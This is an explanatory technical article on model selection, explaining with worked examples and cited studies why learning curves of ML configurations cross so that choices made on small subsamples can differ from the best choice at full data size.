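# Why rankings of learning configurations at small training sizes can differ from rankings at full data size

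## Learning curves, crossings and the cost of a wrong choice

Model selection in machine learning is the task of choosing, from many ways to build a predictor, the one that will make the smallest error on new data. The thorough method is to train every candidate on all the available data and compare the results. That often takes too much computation, so people train the candidates on a small part of the data and then train only the winner on all of it. This works if the candidate that leads at the small size also leads, or nearly leads, at the full size. But two candidates can switch order as the data grow, and then the comparison on the small part picks the wrong one.

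Each candidate is a configuration, which is a complete choice of learning algorithm, model and hyperparameter values. Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training, such as the depth of a decision tree. The full dataset has N examples, and a subsample of n of them stands in for the whole. The expected error of a predictor is its average loss on new cases from the same source as the training data. For a classifier, this is usually the share of cases it gets wrong.

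### Learning curves and training curves

A learning curve shows how the error of a configuration depends on the amount of training data. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, define it as an average. Draw a training set of n examples at random, train on it, and take the expected error of the resulting predictor; then average over all the training sets that the draw could have produced. In symbols, the learning curve of configuration c is

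e_c(n) = E[ R(c trained on S_n) ],

where S_n is the random training set and R the expected error on new data. The outer average matters because the result from a single subsample can lie far from it.

Nobody can compute this expectation exactly because the true distribution of the data is unknown. In practice, researchers estimate it at a limited number of training sizes, which Mohr and van Rijn (2022) call anchors in *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning*. Good estimates take a lot of training. For example, the database in *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) contains curves from 28 learning algorithms on 265 datasets. Its anchors start at 16 examples and increase by about 9% each time, with 25 different splits of the data at every anchor.

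Many people, especially in the neural-network literature, also use "learning curve" for a plot of error against the number of steps or epochs (passes through the training data) in a single training run. Viering and Loog call that plot a training curve. A training curve follows one run on a fixed set of examples, while each point on a learning curve comes from a separate run with a different number of examples. Mohr and van Rijn write both as slices of one function C(a, s, t), for algorithm a, s examples and t iterations. Fixing s and varying t gives the training curve. Varying s, and training each time until training has settled, gives the learning curve. Increasing t doesn't give a run more than s examples to learn from. Rankings taken partway through a training run can also mislead, but for different reasons.

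### A pair of curves that cross

Suppose that two configurations, A and B, have these learning curves, and that the full dataset has N = 8,100 examples:

e_A(n) = 0.20 + 1/√n  
e_B(n) = 0.10 + 4/√n

The first term is the level that the error approaches with unlimited data, and the second is the part that more data removes. B has the lower floor and the longer way to go. (Flexible models often look like B and simple ones like A.)

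| Training size n | Error of A | Error of B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.300 | 0.500 | A |
| 300 | 0.258 | 0.331 | A |
| 900 | 0.233 | 0.233 | tie |
| 2,700 | 0.219 | 0.177 | B |
| 8,100 | 0.211 | 0.144 | B |

The curves meet where 0.10 = 3/√n, which gives √n = 30 and n = 900. A crossing is a training size at which two learning curves change order. A ranking reversal occurs when two configurations rank in opposite orders at a small size n and the full size N. If the curves are smooth, a reversal requires a crossing between those sizes. But a crossing doesn't always produce a reversal, because two curves that cross twice end in their original order.

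With more than two candidates, the top of the ranking is what counts. Krueger, Panknin and Braun (2012), in *Fast Cross-Validation via Sequential Testing*, write c*_n for the configuration with the lowest expected error at size n; the best at full size is then c*_N. Here c*_300 is A and c*_8,100 is B. The cost of choosing at size n is the regret, the full-size error of the chosen configuration minus the full-size error of the best one available:

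regret(n) = e_{c*_n}(N) − e_{c*_N}(N)

Choosing at n = 300 means training A on all 8,100 examples and getting an error of 0.211, when B would have given 0.144. The regret is about 0.067, which makes the error rate nearly 50% higher than B's. A subsample of 899 examples is no better than one of 100, because both lead to choosing A. There is no regret with any subsample larger than 900, because B is then chosen.

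Krueger and colleagues study a slightly different gap, between the winner's error when trained on the subsample and the best full-size error. At n = 300 that gap is 0.258 − 0.144, or about 0.113. Retraining A on the full data removes about 0.047 of it. The remaining 0.067 is the regret, which retraining A cannot remove.

The learning curves of real algorithms often cross. Viering and Loog cite a comparison of logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, with decision trees, in which the curves crossed on 15 of 36 datasets. In another comparison, of naive Bayes with logistic regression, they crossed on 7 of 15. These counts may well be too low, because a crossing beyond the largest available training size can't be observed. Some papers have argued that curves do not cross, and in at least one of them the likely reason is that the available training sets were too small to show the crossings.

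Yan and colleagues tested how crossings affect successive halving, a method that repeatedly drops the worst performers and trains the survivors on more data. They ran it on one group of five algorithms whose curves rarely cross and another whose curves cross often. In the first group, the method almost always ended with the best algorithm or the runner-up. In the second, it missed both in about 80% of cases when the first comparison used only 16 examples. Starting at 59 examples narrowed the difference. The regrets followed the same pattern. Crossings clearly made the method less reliable here, but Yan and colleagues picked the groups for their contrast, so the 80% figure doesn't estimate the typical failure rate.

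### Why count regret rather than misordered pairs

A popular way to score a small-scale ranking is to compute the share of all pairs of candidates that it puts in the same order as the full-scale results. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) uses this measure and calls it decision accuracy. It is easy to compute and understand, but it gives every pair the same weight, whereas someone choosing a configuration uses only the top-ranked one.

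Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, gives an example from a public collection of language models in which the candidates are 25 bodies of training text, which form 300 pairs. If the worst candidate is moved to the top of the correct ranking, only 24 pairs are out of order, so decision accuracy is still 92%. But anyone who follows that ranking picks the worst text and loses 7.6 percentage points of benchmark accuracy, the largest possible loss. If the best candidate instead stays first and the order of the other 24 is reversed, 276 of the 300 pairs are wrong, but the regret is zero.

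The problem gets worse with more candidates. If a ranking is correct except that it puts the worst of K candidates first, it misorders K − 1 of the K(K − 1)/2 pairs, a share of 2/K. That share is 8% with 25 candidates and 1% with 200, so a ranking of 200 candidates can order 99% of pairs correctly and still lead to the worst possible choice.

Pair counts also ignore the size of the gaps. If two configurations perform almost equally well at full data size, swapping them makes little difference, which is why Yan and colleagues report regret as well as how often their method found the best algorithm. *Model Selection Techniques* (2018), an overview of the statistics, similarly distinguishes identifying the best procedure from getting performance close to the best available. The second goal is easier and is usually what a practitioner wants.

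Pairwise accuracy is still a fair way to compare one small-scale test with another, though it doesn't measure how much a particular decision might lose. Viola's example is a worst case, and real small-scale rankings are seldom so lopsided. Across the 13 smaller model sizes in the same collection, those with higher pairwise accuracy mostly also had lower regret when choosing a text for each benchmark (a rank correlation of 0.82).

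Regret can also be measured for a shortlist. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) defines top-k regret as the gap between the best candidate overall and the best among the k that rank highest in the small runs. For A and B, a shortlist of two reduces the regret to zero at any n but requires a second full training run.

### Reversals that come from noise

The analysis so far assumes exact errors, but in practice they are estimates, so the measured order at size n can be wrong even if the two learning curves never cross. Distinguishing this false reversal from a true one matters because more test examples and repeated runs will correct only the false one. A true reversal goes away only with a larger n.

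Noise is larger than many people expect. Let two classifiers have true errors of 20% and 21%, and test each on its own independent set of 1,000 examples. The standard error of the difference between the two measured rates is

√[(0.20 × 0.80 + 0.21 × 0.79) / 1,000] ≈ 0.018.

The true gap of 0.010 is only 0.55 standard errors, so under the normal approximation the measured order is wrong about 29% of the time.

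Testing both classifiers on the same 1,000 examples makes the comparison more precise, because examples that both get right or both get wrong cancel out of the difference in error rates. If both fail on 17% of examples, the first alone fails on 3% and the second alone on 4%, the error rates are still 20% and 21%, but only 7% of the examples add noise to the difference. Its standard error falls to about 0.0084, and the chance of ranking the classifiers in the wrong order falls to about 12%. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 1,900 shared examples, compared with about 8,800 in each of two separate test sets.

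*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains that pairing reduces the variance when the two models tend to agree on which questions are easy and which are hard. If their failures were unrelated, the shared test set would not help. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives figures for HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions. Two language models near 50% accuracy must differ by about 11 percentage points to reach the usual 5% significance level in an unpaired comparison, and by about 8 in a paired one. Language models can also answer the same question differently from one attempt to the next, and averaging over many attempts as well as pairing lowers the required difference to between 2 and 4 points.

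Training is also noisy, because a different subsample or random starting point produces a different predictor. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) recommends pairing here as well, with both algorithms using the same random seeds within each pair of runs and new seeds for the next pair. The natural counterpart for subsamples is to train every configuration on the same subsample, then repeat the whole comparison on others.

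Noise does the most harm near a crossing. With separate test sets of 1,000 examples, and ignoring training noise, a comparison of A and B goes wrong less than 1% of the time at n = 2,700, but about 39% of the time at n = 1,000, where their errors differ by only 0.005. That difference matters little at n = 1,000, but the chosen configuration will run at N = 8,100, where A's error is 0.067 higher than B's.

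### The smaller training sets inside cross-validation

Even k-fold cross-validation, the standard way of comparing configurations on "all" the data, trains on a subsample. It splits the data into k equal parts, trains on k − 1 of them, tests on the remaining part, and repeats until each part has been the test set once. Each training run therefore uses only (k − 1)/k of the examples. With N = 8,100, that is 6,480 examples for five folds and 7,290 for ten.

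For A and B this is harmless, because both sizes are far above the crossing. If the full dataset had only 1,000 examples, five-fold cross-validation would compare them at n = 800, where A is ahead (0.235 against 0.241), although B is ahead at 1,000 (0.226 against 0.232). Choosing A would then give a regret of about 0.005. Regret is typically this small when the curves are smooth and n is this close to N, because two configurations that swap ranks between n and N cannot be far apart at N.

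Holding out more data for testing leaves less for training, which may make the ranking less reliable. *Model Selection Techniques* describes a choice among six small neural networks for recognising handwritten digits. The selected network's accuracy was 92.99% when the smallest share of the data was held out for validation and 72.24% when the largest was. The overview attributes the drop to the training set becoming too small for its ranking to represent the ranking on the full data. It does not make clear whether the selected network was then trained on all the data, so part of the drop may come from training on less data.

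However, adding data to both the training and the validation part can make it harder to tell which of two procedures is better. Zhang and Yang (2015) discuss this effect, known as the cross-validation paradox, in *Cross-validation for selecting a model selection procedure*. *Model Selection Techniques* demonstrates it with two linear regressions, one using only the two variables that matter and the other adding a useless third. With 20 examples for training and 80 for validation, cross-validation selected the correct model in 98.3% of trials. With 220 for training and 280 for validation, it did so in only 92.5%.

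A rough calculation shows why. With n_t training and n_v validation examples, the harm done by the useless variable shrinks like 1/n_t, while the noise in the comparison shrinks like 1/√(n_t n_v). The ratio of harm to noise is therefore √(n_v/n_t), which fell from 2 to about 1.1 as the data grew. The paradox is confined to candidates that converge on each other this quickly. According to *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (2009), it holds for algorithms whose error approaches its limit at the parametric rate, the fast rate typical of a correct model with a fixed number of coefficients. Yang (2007), in *Consistency of cross validation for comparing regression procedures*, shows that when two procedures converge at the same slower, nonparametric rate, the validation part need not be larger than the training part. The paradox applies even less to A and B, because the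 gap between them widens towards 0.10 as n grows. Where the paradox does apply, wrong choices do less harm as they become more frequent, because the two regressions come to make almost the same predictions.

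## Why flexible models overtake simple ones as data grows

A simple model needs few examples to get close to its best performance, but that performance may not be very good. A flexible model can come closer to the true pattern but needs more data to do so. This is the usual explanation of why learning curves cross, and it rests on splitting a predictor's error into two parts.

### Approximation error and estimation error

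If the inputs don't fully determine the answer, no predictor can get below a certain error. Call that error R*. Let F be the set of predictors that a configuration can produce, such as all linear classifiers, and let f_F be the best of them. Training on n examples usually yields some other member of the set, f_n. Its excess over R* splits exactly:

R(f_n) − R* = [R(f_F) − R*] + [R(f_n) − R(f_F)]

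The first bracket is the approximation error. More data doesn't reduce it, because no member of F does better than f_F. The second is the estimation error, which arises because the member of F is chosen using a finite sample. *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks* (Hoiem, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) makes much the same division between what it calls bias and variance, and notes that classifiers with more parameters tend to have less bias and more variance.

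A short argument shows why the estimation error depends on both F and n. Suppose that F contains M predictors. The training error of any one of them, fixed in advance, is an average over n independent examples, and Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that it differs from the true error by more than ε to 2·exp(−2nε²). The chance that this happens to at least one of the M predictors is at most M times larger. Setting that total equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives

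ε = √[ ln(2M/δ) / 2n ].

So with probability at least 1 − δ, the training error of every predictor in F is within ε of its true error. If training picks the predictor f_n with the lowest training error, then the training error of f_n is no higher than that of f_F. Each of these two training errors is off by at most ε, so the estimation error is at most 2ε.

A model with d parameters of b bits each can take 2^(bd) forms, so ln M is proportional to d and the bound scales as √(d/n). For parameters that vary continuously, theorists replace the count M with the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For many models, this dimension is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. The typical bound is then on the order of √(d log n / n).

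With ten 32-bit parameters, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound on the estimation error is about 0.21. With 1,000 parameters, the bound is 2.1, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. This model has a hundred times the parameters and needs nearly a hundred times as many examples, about 980,000, to bring the bound back down to 0.21.

### Why a crossing is likely but hard to locate

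Suppose that the actual estimation errors shrink like 1/√n, and write a for approximation error and c for the constant in front. A simple model S and a flexible model F have the learning curves

e_S(n) = R* + a_S + c_S/√n  
e_F(n) = R* + a_F + c_F/√n.

If the simple model has the larger a and the smaller c, the curves cross once, at

n = [ (c_F − c_S) / (a_S − a_F) ]².

The simple model leads below that size and the flexible one above it. (Configurations A and B from the previous section have curves of this form, and the formula gives their crossing at 900.)

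This crossover does not always occur. If the simple class contains the true function, neither model has any approximation error, and the flexible model matches the simple one only in the limit of infinite data. A flexible model may also have the smaller c, if its design happens to favour functions like the true one, and then it has lower error at every size. Even if the curves cross, they may do so below the smallest subsample that anyone would use, or beyond N.

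Putting theoretical bounds into the formula doesn't locate the crossing either. These bounds must hold for every possible data distribution, so they usually lie far above the actual error, and by different amounts for different models. Subtracting one upper bound from another doesn't bound the difference between the errors. The square also magnifies errors in c. If the real values of c are a tenth of those in the bounds, the crossing comes at a hundredth of the calculated size. The approximation errors are also unknown, because they depend on the unknown distribution.

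The 1/√n rate is also an assumption. Hoiem and colleagues cite measurements on neural networks in which the error often falls much more slowly, and they point out that the rate can change when a model's settings depend on n. A decision tree, for example, grows more branches as examples arrive, so F expands and the approximation error falls as well. A linear model with a fixed list of coefficients cannot expand F, so its curve must level off.

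### Naive Bayes and logistic regression

*On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001) provides the clearest theoretical case by comparing naive Bayes with logistic regression, two learners that choose from the same set F. Naive Bayes is a generative classifier, meaning that it models how inputs and labels occur together. A naive Bayes spam filter counts how often each word occurs in spam and in other mail, and combines the counts as if words occurred independently within each kind of mail. Logistic regression is discriminative, meaning that it fits the weight of each word directly to the task of telling the two kinds of mail apart. Both produce linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold.

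With unlimited data, logistic regression reaches the best linear classifier, although the proof assumes a version that minimises the number of training mistakes. Naive Bayes also reaches a linear classifier, so its final error is at least as high, but it may get there with far fewer examples. With p features, logistic regression needs on the order of p examples to come within a fixed distance of its final error, while naive Bayes needs only on the order of log p under conditions described below. Going from a thousand features to a million therefore multiplies the number of examples needed by 1,000 for logistic regression and by 2 for naive Bayes.

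The logarithm comes from the same counting argument as before. Logistic regression searches a set whose effective size is exponential in p, and the logarithm of that size is proportional to p. Naive Bayes instead estimates about 2p separate proportions by counting, and all of them must be accurate at once. The chance that at least one is off by more than ε is at most about 2p times the chance for a single proportion, so the required number of examples grows like (1/ε²)·log p.

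Even when the estimated proportions are accurate, their small errors can add up to a wrong prediction. The classifier's score is a sum of p terms, each of which may be off by about √(log p / n), so the score may be off by p times that. This error changes a prediction only if the ideal score was close enough to zero, so Ng and Jordan require that few scores lie near zero. It helps if a fixed fraction of the features carry information about the class, because the average score then grows in proportion to p. The scores must also not be too spread out. If the features are independent within each class, the share of scores near zero shrinks exponentially with p. Strong dependence between features can violate this condition, and then the logarithmic rate no longer follows.

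This crossing comes from the independence assumption in naive Bayes, not from the number of parameters, which is the same for both learners. The assumption leaves naive Bayes with much less to learn from the data, but a false assumption also causes an error that more data can't remove. So the final level of a learning curve depends on the training procedure as well as the model class.

Ng and Jordan tested the prediction on 15 small public datasets, averaging over 1,000 random splits of each. Naive Bayes often did better with little training data, but logistic regression caught up or overtook it as the training set grew. In a few cases logistic regression never caught up, mainly on datasets that may have been too small for it to do so.

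In 1975, Efron had found only a modest difference in efficiency between logistic regression and a generative counterpart. Ng and Jordan attribute the contrast with their own result partly to Efron's generative model, which estimated the correlations between all pairs of features and so needed at least about p examples. The fast rate comes from the naive assumption, not from generative modelling in general. Xue and Titterington challenged the 2001 findings in 2008 with experiments and an analysis of efficiency, according to *Generative or Discriminative?* (Kasa, Gupta and colleagues, 2025).

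*Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) strengthened the result by extending the two rates from two classes to any fixed number. It also analysed logistic regression as people actually fit it, by minimising a smooth loss instead of the count of mistakes. In its experiments on image features from large pretrained vision models, naive Bayes converged faster in every setting. The paper reported that naive Bayes led early and logistic regression later overtook it when the features came from models trained on labelled images. Faster convergence doesn't guarantee an early lead, because a classifier can settle quickly at an error rate that is already higher than the other's.

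### Trees against logistic regression on 36 datasets

The comparison mentioned in the previous section, which found crossings on 15 of 36 datasets, comes from *Tree Induction vs. Logistic Regression* (Perlich, Provost and Simonoff, 2003). It remains one of the most thorough tests of the standard account on real data. All the datasets had two classes, and their largest training sets ranged from 320 to 1.2 million examples. Perlich and colleagues built the trees with C4.5, a standard program, using its default settings, and tested both single trees and averages of ten (a technique called bagging). Each learning curve was the mean of ten runs, and every method used the same training and test sets. They counted two methods as different only if neither mean lay within one standard deviation of the other.

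They scored accuracy and the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a classifier gives a random member of one class a higher score than a random member of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. They sorted the datasets by the highest AUC any method achieved, as a measure of how separable the classes are. The counts below are derived from their results for each dataset. One method "overtakes" another if it is better at large sizes but not at small ones.

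| Result | Highest AUC 0.85 or more | Highest AUC 0.80 or less | Too easy to compare | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees overtake | 9 | 2 | 0 | 11 |
| Logistic regression overtakes | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Trees lead throughout | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Logistic regression leads throughout | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| No clear winner at full size | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Differs between accuracy and AUC | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

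A single method led at every training size on only 14 datasets. The most extreme crossing was on Patent, the largest dataset, where the trees overtook logistic regression only above 100,000 examples. Even a subsample of 60,000 examples, 5% of the full 1.2 million, would have been too small to show that the trees were better.

Trees overtook logistic regression in 11 of the 15 crossings, which fits the standard account. Logistic regression overtook trees in the other four, but at least two of these are probably not counterexamples. The curves start at about five examples per coefficient of the logistic model, where an unrestricted fit has a large estimation error of its own. On two of the four data sets, Firm Reputation and Internet shopping, Perlich and colleagues found that versions of logistic regression that drop or shrink coefficients did better at small sizes. Plain logistic regression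 was overfitting at those sizes, and more data corrected the problem.

The training size at which the curves cross also depends on the performance measure. On Adult, a census dataset, trees became more accurate than logistic regression at around 10,000 examples but still had a lower AUC at 40,000. In general, the trees needed more data to rank cases well than to classify them well, so the AUC curves never crossed before the accuracy curves did.

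To show how much the choice of training size matters, Perlich and colleagues compared the same methods on the same datasets, using either the sizes that most favoured trees or those that most favoured logistic regression. On accuracy, trees had 22 wins, 13 ties and 1 loss with the sizes that favoured them, but 8 wins, 14 ties and 14 losses with the sizes that favoured logistic regression. On AUC, their results went from 23 wins, 11 ties and 2 losses to 10 wins, 9 ties and 17 losses.

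Small training sets probably partly explain why Lim, Loh and Shih found in 2000 that logistic regression made 7% fewer errors than C4.5, averaged over 32 datasets. Their training sets averaged 900 examples, whereas the curves in the 2003 comparison ended at an average of 60,000 and a median of 12,800.

### When one method leads at every size

The table also shows that the more accurate method varied with the highest AUC. Where the highest AUC was 0.85 or more, trees were more accurate at full size on all but two datasets. Where it was 0.80 or less and the methods differed, logistic regression was more accurate on six datasets, tied on two and less accurate on two. No dataset fell between 0.80 and 0.85.

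Perlich and colleagues explain this in terms of signal and noise. A tree-building program tries a huge number of splits. If the classes separate well, the search finds real structure that a linear model can't represent. If they overlap heavily, it fits accidental patterns. In the notation above, noise raises the tree's c much more than logistic regression's, which moves the crossing to a larger n. As a quick way to choose between the two, they suggest training a tree on as much data as is practical, then continuing with trees if its AUC is at least 0.85 and trying logistic regression if it is low.

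The criterion is less reliable on a subsample. The AUC of the trees was still rising at the largest sizes on almost every dataset, so a smaller sample makes the classes look less separable than they are. Perlich and colleagues use this to explain the two exceptions in the low group, Patent and Bacteria, whose highest AUCs of 0.75 and 0.79 might have passed 0.80 with more data. That is plausible, but the same reasoning can be used to explain away cases where the criterion fails. The highest AUC also depends partly on the outcome, because a tree that wins by a wide margin raises it. The criterion is better as a description of which problems suit trees than as a test at small n.

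An earlier study found fewer crossings. In *Scaling Up the Accuracy of Naive-Bayes Classifiers* (1996), Kohavi plotted learning curves for naive Bayes and C4.5 decision trees on nine datasets. Naive Bayes did better on three and C4.5 on six, and Kohavi concluded that in most cases "even with much more data, the learning curves will not cross". By Perlich and colleagues' reading, one method led at every training size in eight of the nine plots.

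The two studies compared different pairs of algorithms, so they don't directly contradict each other. In Kohavi's study, naive Bayes led on three datasets, all with fewer than 5,000 training examples, while the trees led on the three largest datasets. The claim about much more data was an extrapolation, and the Patent curves show how much data it can take before two curves cross. But one of the datasets where naive Bayes led was led24, a simulated digit display whose segments fail independently of one another. Naive Bayes is the correct model for this data, so under the standard account the trees cannot overtake it. Kohavi also plotted training size on a linear scale, which squeezes the smallest sizes, where a simple model is most likely to lead, into the left edge of the plot.

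Perlich and colleagues had no firm rule for predicting whether the learning curves for a dataset would cross or one method would lead throughout. They expected this to depend on how close the true pattern is to linear and on the training size at which the curves begin. Starting at a larger size makes the trees more likely to lead throughout, because the crossing has already happened.

### Large neural networks

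Experiments on image classifiers contradict the bound's implication, read at face value, that a big neural network needs a big training set. Hoiem and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks on 25 to 400 images per class and found that deeper ones made fewer errors without depending more heavily on data, as their learning curves were nearly parallel. In similar experiments without pretraining, *Small Data, Big Decisions* (Bornschein, Visin and Osindero, 2020) found that the best width for a 101-layer network was about the same with 10,000 images as with 1.2 million. Even at about 2.3 images per class, making the network four times as wide as the standard version did no harm. For networks like these, the number of parameters is a poor guide to the estimation error.

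Bornschein and colleagues went further and proposed that if one large network has a lower expected error than another at one training size, it will have a lower expected error at every other training size too. The hypothesis requires that both networks are well tuned, that the datasets come from the same distribution, and that both networks are well beyond the interpolation threshold, the size at which a network can just fit its training set perfectly. In practice, they called a network large enough if doubling its size brought no noticeable gain.

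To test this, they trained networks on four image collections, with training sets ranging from a few examples per class to the full data. They chose the learning rate separately for each architecture and training size, which matters because the best rate changes with the amount of data. Most comparisons used 30 random seeds, but those on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million labelled photographs, used five. They included deliberately mediocre architectures and an attention-based one that they hoped would break the pattern. No two curves crossed by more than the noise. However, they had no theoretical argument for the hypothesis, and small reversals could go undetected where the noise bands overlap.

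If the hypothesis holds, a subsample can be better than the full data for choosing between large networks. Their curves all start at the level of guessing and should all end near R*, so the gap between two networks is widest somewhere in the middle, where it also stands out more clearly from the noise. On ImageNet, 128,000 images gave a clear signal, and training took between a quarter and a seventh as many steps as on the full data.

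Bornschein and colleagues excluded logistic regression because it can't approach R* at any size. That exclusion shows how the hypothesis fits the standard account, in which a crossing requires a difference in approximation error. Networks large enough to represent almost anything have almost no approximation error, so they differ only in estimation error. If their estimation errors shrink at the same rate, the network with the smaller c has the lower error at every training size.

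But another result from 2020 seems to show the opposite. Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced the vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and learns how they relate, whereas a convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image. The transformer did worse than comparable convolutional networks after pretraining on ImageNet, but better after pretraining on about 300 million images. On random subsets of that larger collection, a transformer was well behind a convolutional network that needed similar compute when both were pretrained on 9 million images, and ahead when both were pretrained on 90 million.

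Both findings can be right. The crossing happened at sizes many times larger than Bornschein and colleagues' largest dataset, so their experiments could not have detected it. The network's size relative to the data also matters. A network that can memorise a million images may be unable to memorise 300 million, in which case it has an approximation error again and the hypothesis no longer applies. Convolution also assumes that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in the image. This greatly reduces the data needed when data is scarce but may limit the model as data grows, much like the independence assumption in naive Bayes. Tuning matters too, since later training recipes with heavy data augmentation made transformers competitive on ImageNet alone.

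More recent evidence on text also shows reversals among networks, here between generative and discriminative training. *Generative and Discriminative Text Classification with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) reported Ng and Jordan's pattern in LSTMs, an older type of network for sequences. The generative version did better with little data on all but one dataset, and the discriminative version had lower error on the full data. Kasa and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2025 with transformers trained from scratch on nine text datasets, using between 128 and 4,096 examples as well as the full data.

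The results depended on the size of the network. With a single layer, every method performed close to chance on small samples, so the generative methods had no lead there, and only the discriminative one improved much with more data. With six layers, a generative diffusion model, which learns to restore masked words, was best on small samples, but the discriminative model overtook it as data grew. With 12 layers, two generative models beat the discriminative one on small samples, but a masked language model, trained to fill in missing words and then used to fill in the label, was best on large samples.

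These results don't fully refute the ranking hypothesis, because the models differed more in what they were trained to predict than in architecture, the experiments used only three seeds, and a 12-layer network may not be large enough in Bornschein and colleagues' sense. But the training objective is part of a configuration, and someone who compared these configurations on 256 examples would often have picked the wrong one for the full data.

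Large image networks can cross as well when one depends more on data than the other. Hoiem and colleagues summarise a learning curve near the full size N by its error there, e_N, and a slope that they call data reliance, β_N. If the error falls roughly like 1/√n, then at k times the data it is about

e_N + (1/√k − 1)·β_N.

Quadrupling the training data lowers a model's error by half of its data reliance, β_N, and cutting the data to a quarter raises the error by β_N. In experiments, an ensemble of three 50-layer networks had a higher error than one wide 50-layer network at 400 images per class. With few images, the ensemble did better because its data reliance was lower.

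## Why the best hyperparameter value shifts with training size

The learning curves of two settings of the same learner can cross, just as those of two different learners can. Many hyperparameters control how closely a model fits its training data, and a larger training set usually supports a closer fit. When it does, the value that works best on a subsample is wrong for the full dataset. Sometimes the shift follows a known formula, so practitioners can tune on a subsample and correct the result.

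### Kernel smoothing

Kernel smoothing estimates a curve from scattered points. To predict the outcome at a position x, it averages the outcomes of nearby examples and gives the nearest ones the most weight. The bandwidth h sets how far "nearby" extends.

A wide bandwidth flattens the peaks of the true curve. If the curve is smooth, the slopes on the two sides of x roughly cancel, and the remaining bias grows like h². Its contribution to the squared error therefore grows like h⁴. A narrow bandwidth has a different problem, because the number of examples within reach is proportional to nh, so noise in their average adds a squared error proportional to 1/(nh). The expected squared error, apart from the noise that no predictor can remove, is approximately

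error(h, n) = B·h⁴ + V/(nh).

B depends on the shape of the true curve and V on the noise. Barreiro-Ures, Cao and Francisco-Fernández (2021), in *Bagging cross-validated bandwidth selection in nonparametric regression estimation*, start from this standard formula. Setting its derivative with respect to h to zero gives the best bandwidth:

h* = (V/4B)^(1/5) · n^(−1/5).

For a fixed bandwidth h, the first term is approximation error and the second is estimation error, so each bandwidth's learning curve levels off at its own error value.

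The best bandwidth shifts slowly with training size because of the fifth root. Since 32 = 2⁵, tuning on 1/32 of the data gives a bandwidth only twice as wide as the best one for the full data. Using it on the full data still raises the total to 3.6 times its lowest possible value. At the best bandwidth, the second term is four times the first, so the two can be scaled to 1 and 4. Doubling h multiplies the first term by 16 and halves the second, which raises the total from 5 to 18. The two bandwidths' curves cross at about 13% of the full data, and on any smaller subsample their ranking is reversed.

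Tuning on a tenth of the data makes the bandwidth 1.58 times too wide and increases this error by 77%. Tuning with five-fold cross-validation, which trains on 80% of the data, increases it by less than half a percent.

### Ridge regression and the two ways to write a penalty

Ridge regression fits a linear model while penalising large coefficients. This pulls the coefficients towards zero, which adds bias but reduces noise. There are two common ways to write what it minimises:

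summed loss: Σ (y_i − prediction_i)² + Λ·Σ β_j²  
mean loss: (1/n)·Σ (y_i − prediction_i)² + λ·Σ β_j²

Multiplying the second line by n gives the first with Λ = nλ, so the two versions produce the same models under different labels.

The best penalty is easy to derive for an orthogonal design, in which the features are uncorrelated and each has a mean square of 1. Ordinary least squares then estimates a coefficient β with variance σ²/n, where σ² is the noise variance. Ridge regression multiplies that estimate by n/(n + Λ). The squared bias of the result is β²Λ²/(n + Λ)² and its variance is nσ²/(n + Λ)², so the expected squared error is

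(Λ²β² + nσ²) / (n + Λ)².

This is lowest at Λ = σ²/β² for every n. The best penalty on the mean loss is therefore λ = σ²/(nβ²), which falls as 1/n.

When σ² = 1 and β² = 0.01, the best penalty for a summed loss is 100 at every training size, while the best penalty for a mean loss falls from 1 at n = 100 to 0.01 at n = 10,000. The table shows the excess error per coefficient.

| n | Mean-loss penalty 1 | Mean-loss penalty 0.01 | Summed-loss penalty 100 |
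|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.00500 | 0.00980 | 0.00500 |
| 1,000 | 0.00275 | 0.00098 | 0.00091 |
| 10,000 | 0.00253 | 0.00010 | 0.00010 |

Tuning the mean-loss penalty on 100 examples gives a value of 1. Keeping that value for 10,000 examples leads to about 25 times the lowest possible excess error, because a mean-loss penalty of 1 halves every coefficient at every training size, so the error never falls below 0.0025. Tuning the summed-loss penalty on the same 100 examples gives a value of 100, which is still the best value for 10,000 examples.

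The ranking reversal between the first two columns is an artefact of how the penalty is written. The best penalty reflects the ratio of the noise to the typical squared coefficient, which doesn't depend on the number of examples, but the mean-loss form divides this ratio by n. The shift in the bandwidth is real, because h is a distance along the x-axis and the best distance shrinks as n grows. Someone could write h as c·n^(−1/5) and tune c instead, but that assumes something about how smooth the true curve is.

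Implementations differ in which form they use, so it is worth checking. In the Python library scikit-learn, ridge regression uses the summed loss, while the lasso, a related method that can set coefficients to exactly zero, uses the mean loss.

The 1/n rule doesn't require an orthogonal design. Liu and Dobriban (2019), in *Ridge Regression*, studied the case where the coefficients are random with mean zero and the numbers of examples and features grow together. The best mean-loss penalty is again σ²/n divided by the average squared coefficient. They point out that K-fold cross-validation, which trains on (K − 1)/K of the data, therefore gives a penalty too large by a factor of K/(K − 1). They correct this by multiplying the penalty by (K − 1)/K, or 0.8 for five folds.

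On two real datasets, the correction brought the penalty closer to its best value but barely improved the predictions. It lowered the test error by 0.00024 on a dataset about songs, where the lowest achievable error was 0.8480, and by 0.0022 on one about flights, where the lowest was 0.1353. The formula would suggest small gains like these, since in the example above a penalty 25% too large raises the excess error by only about 1% at n = 100.

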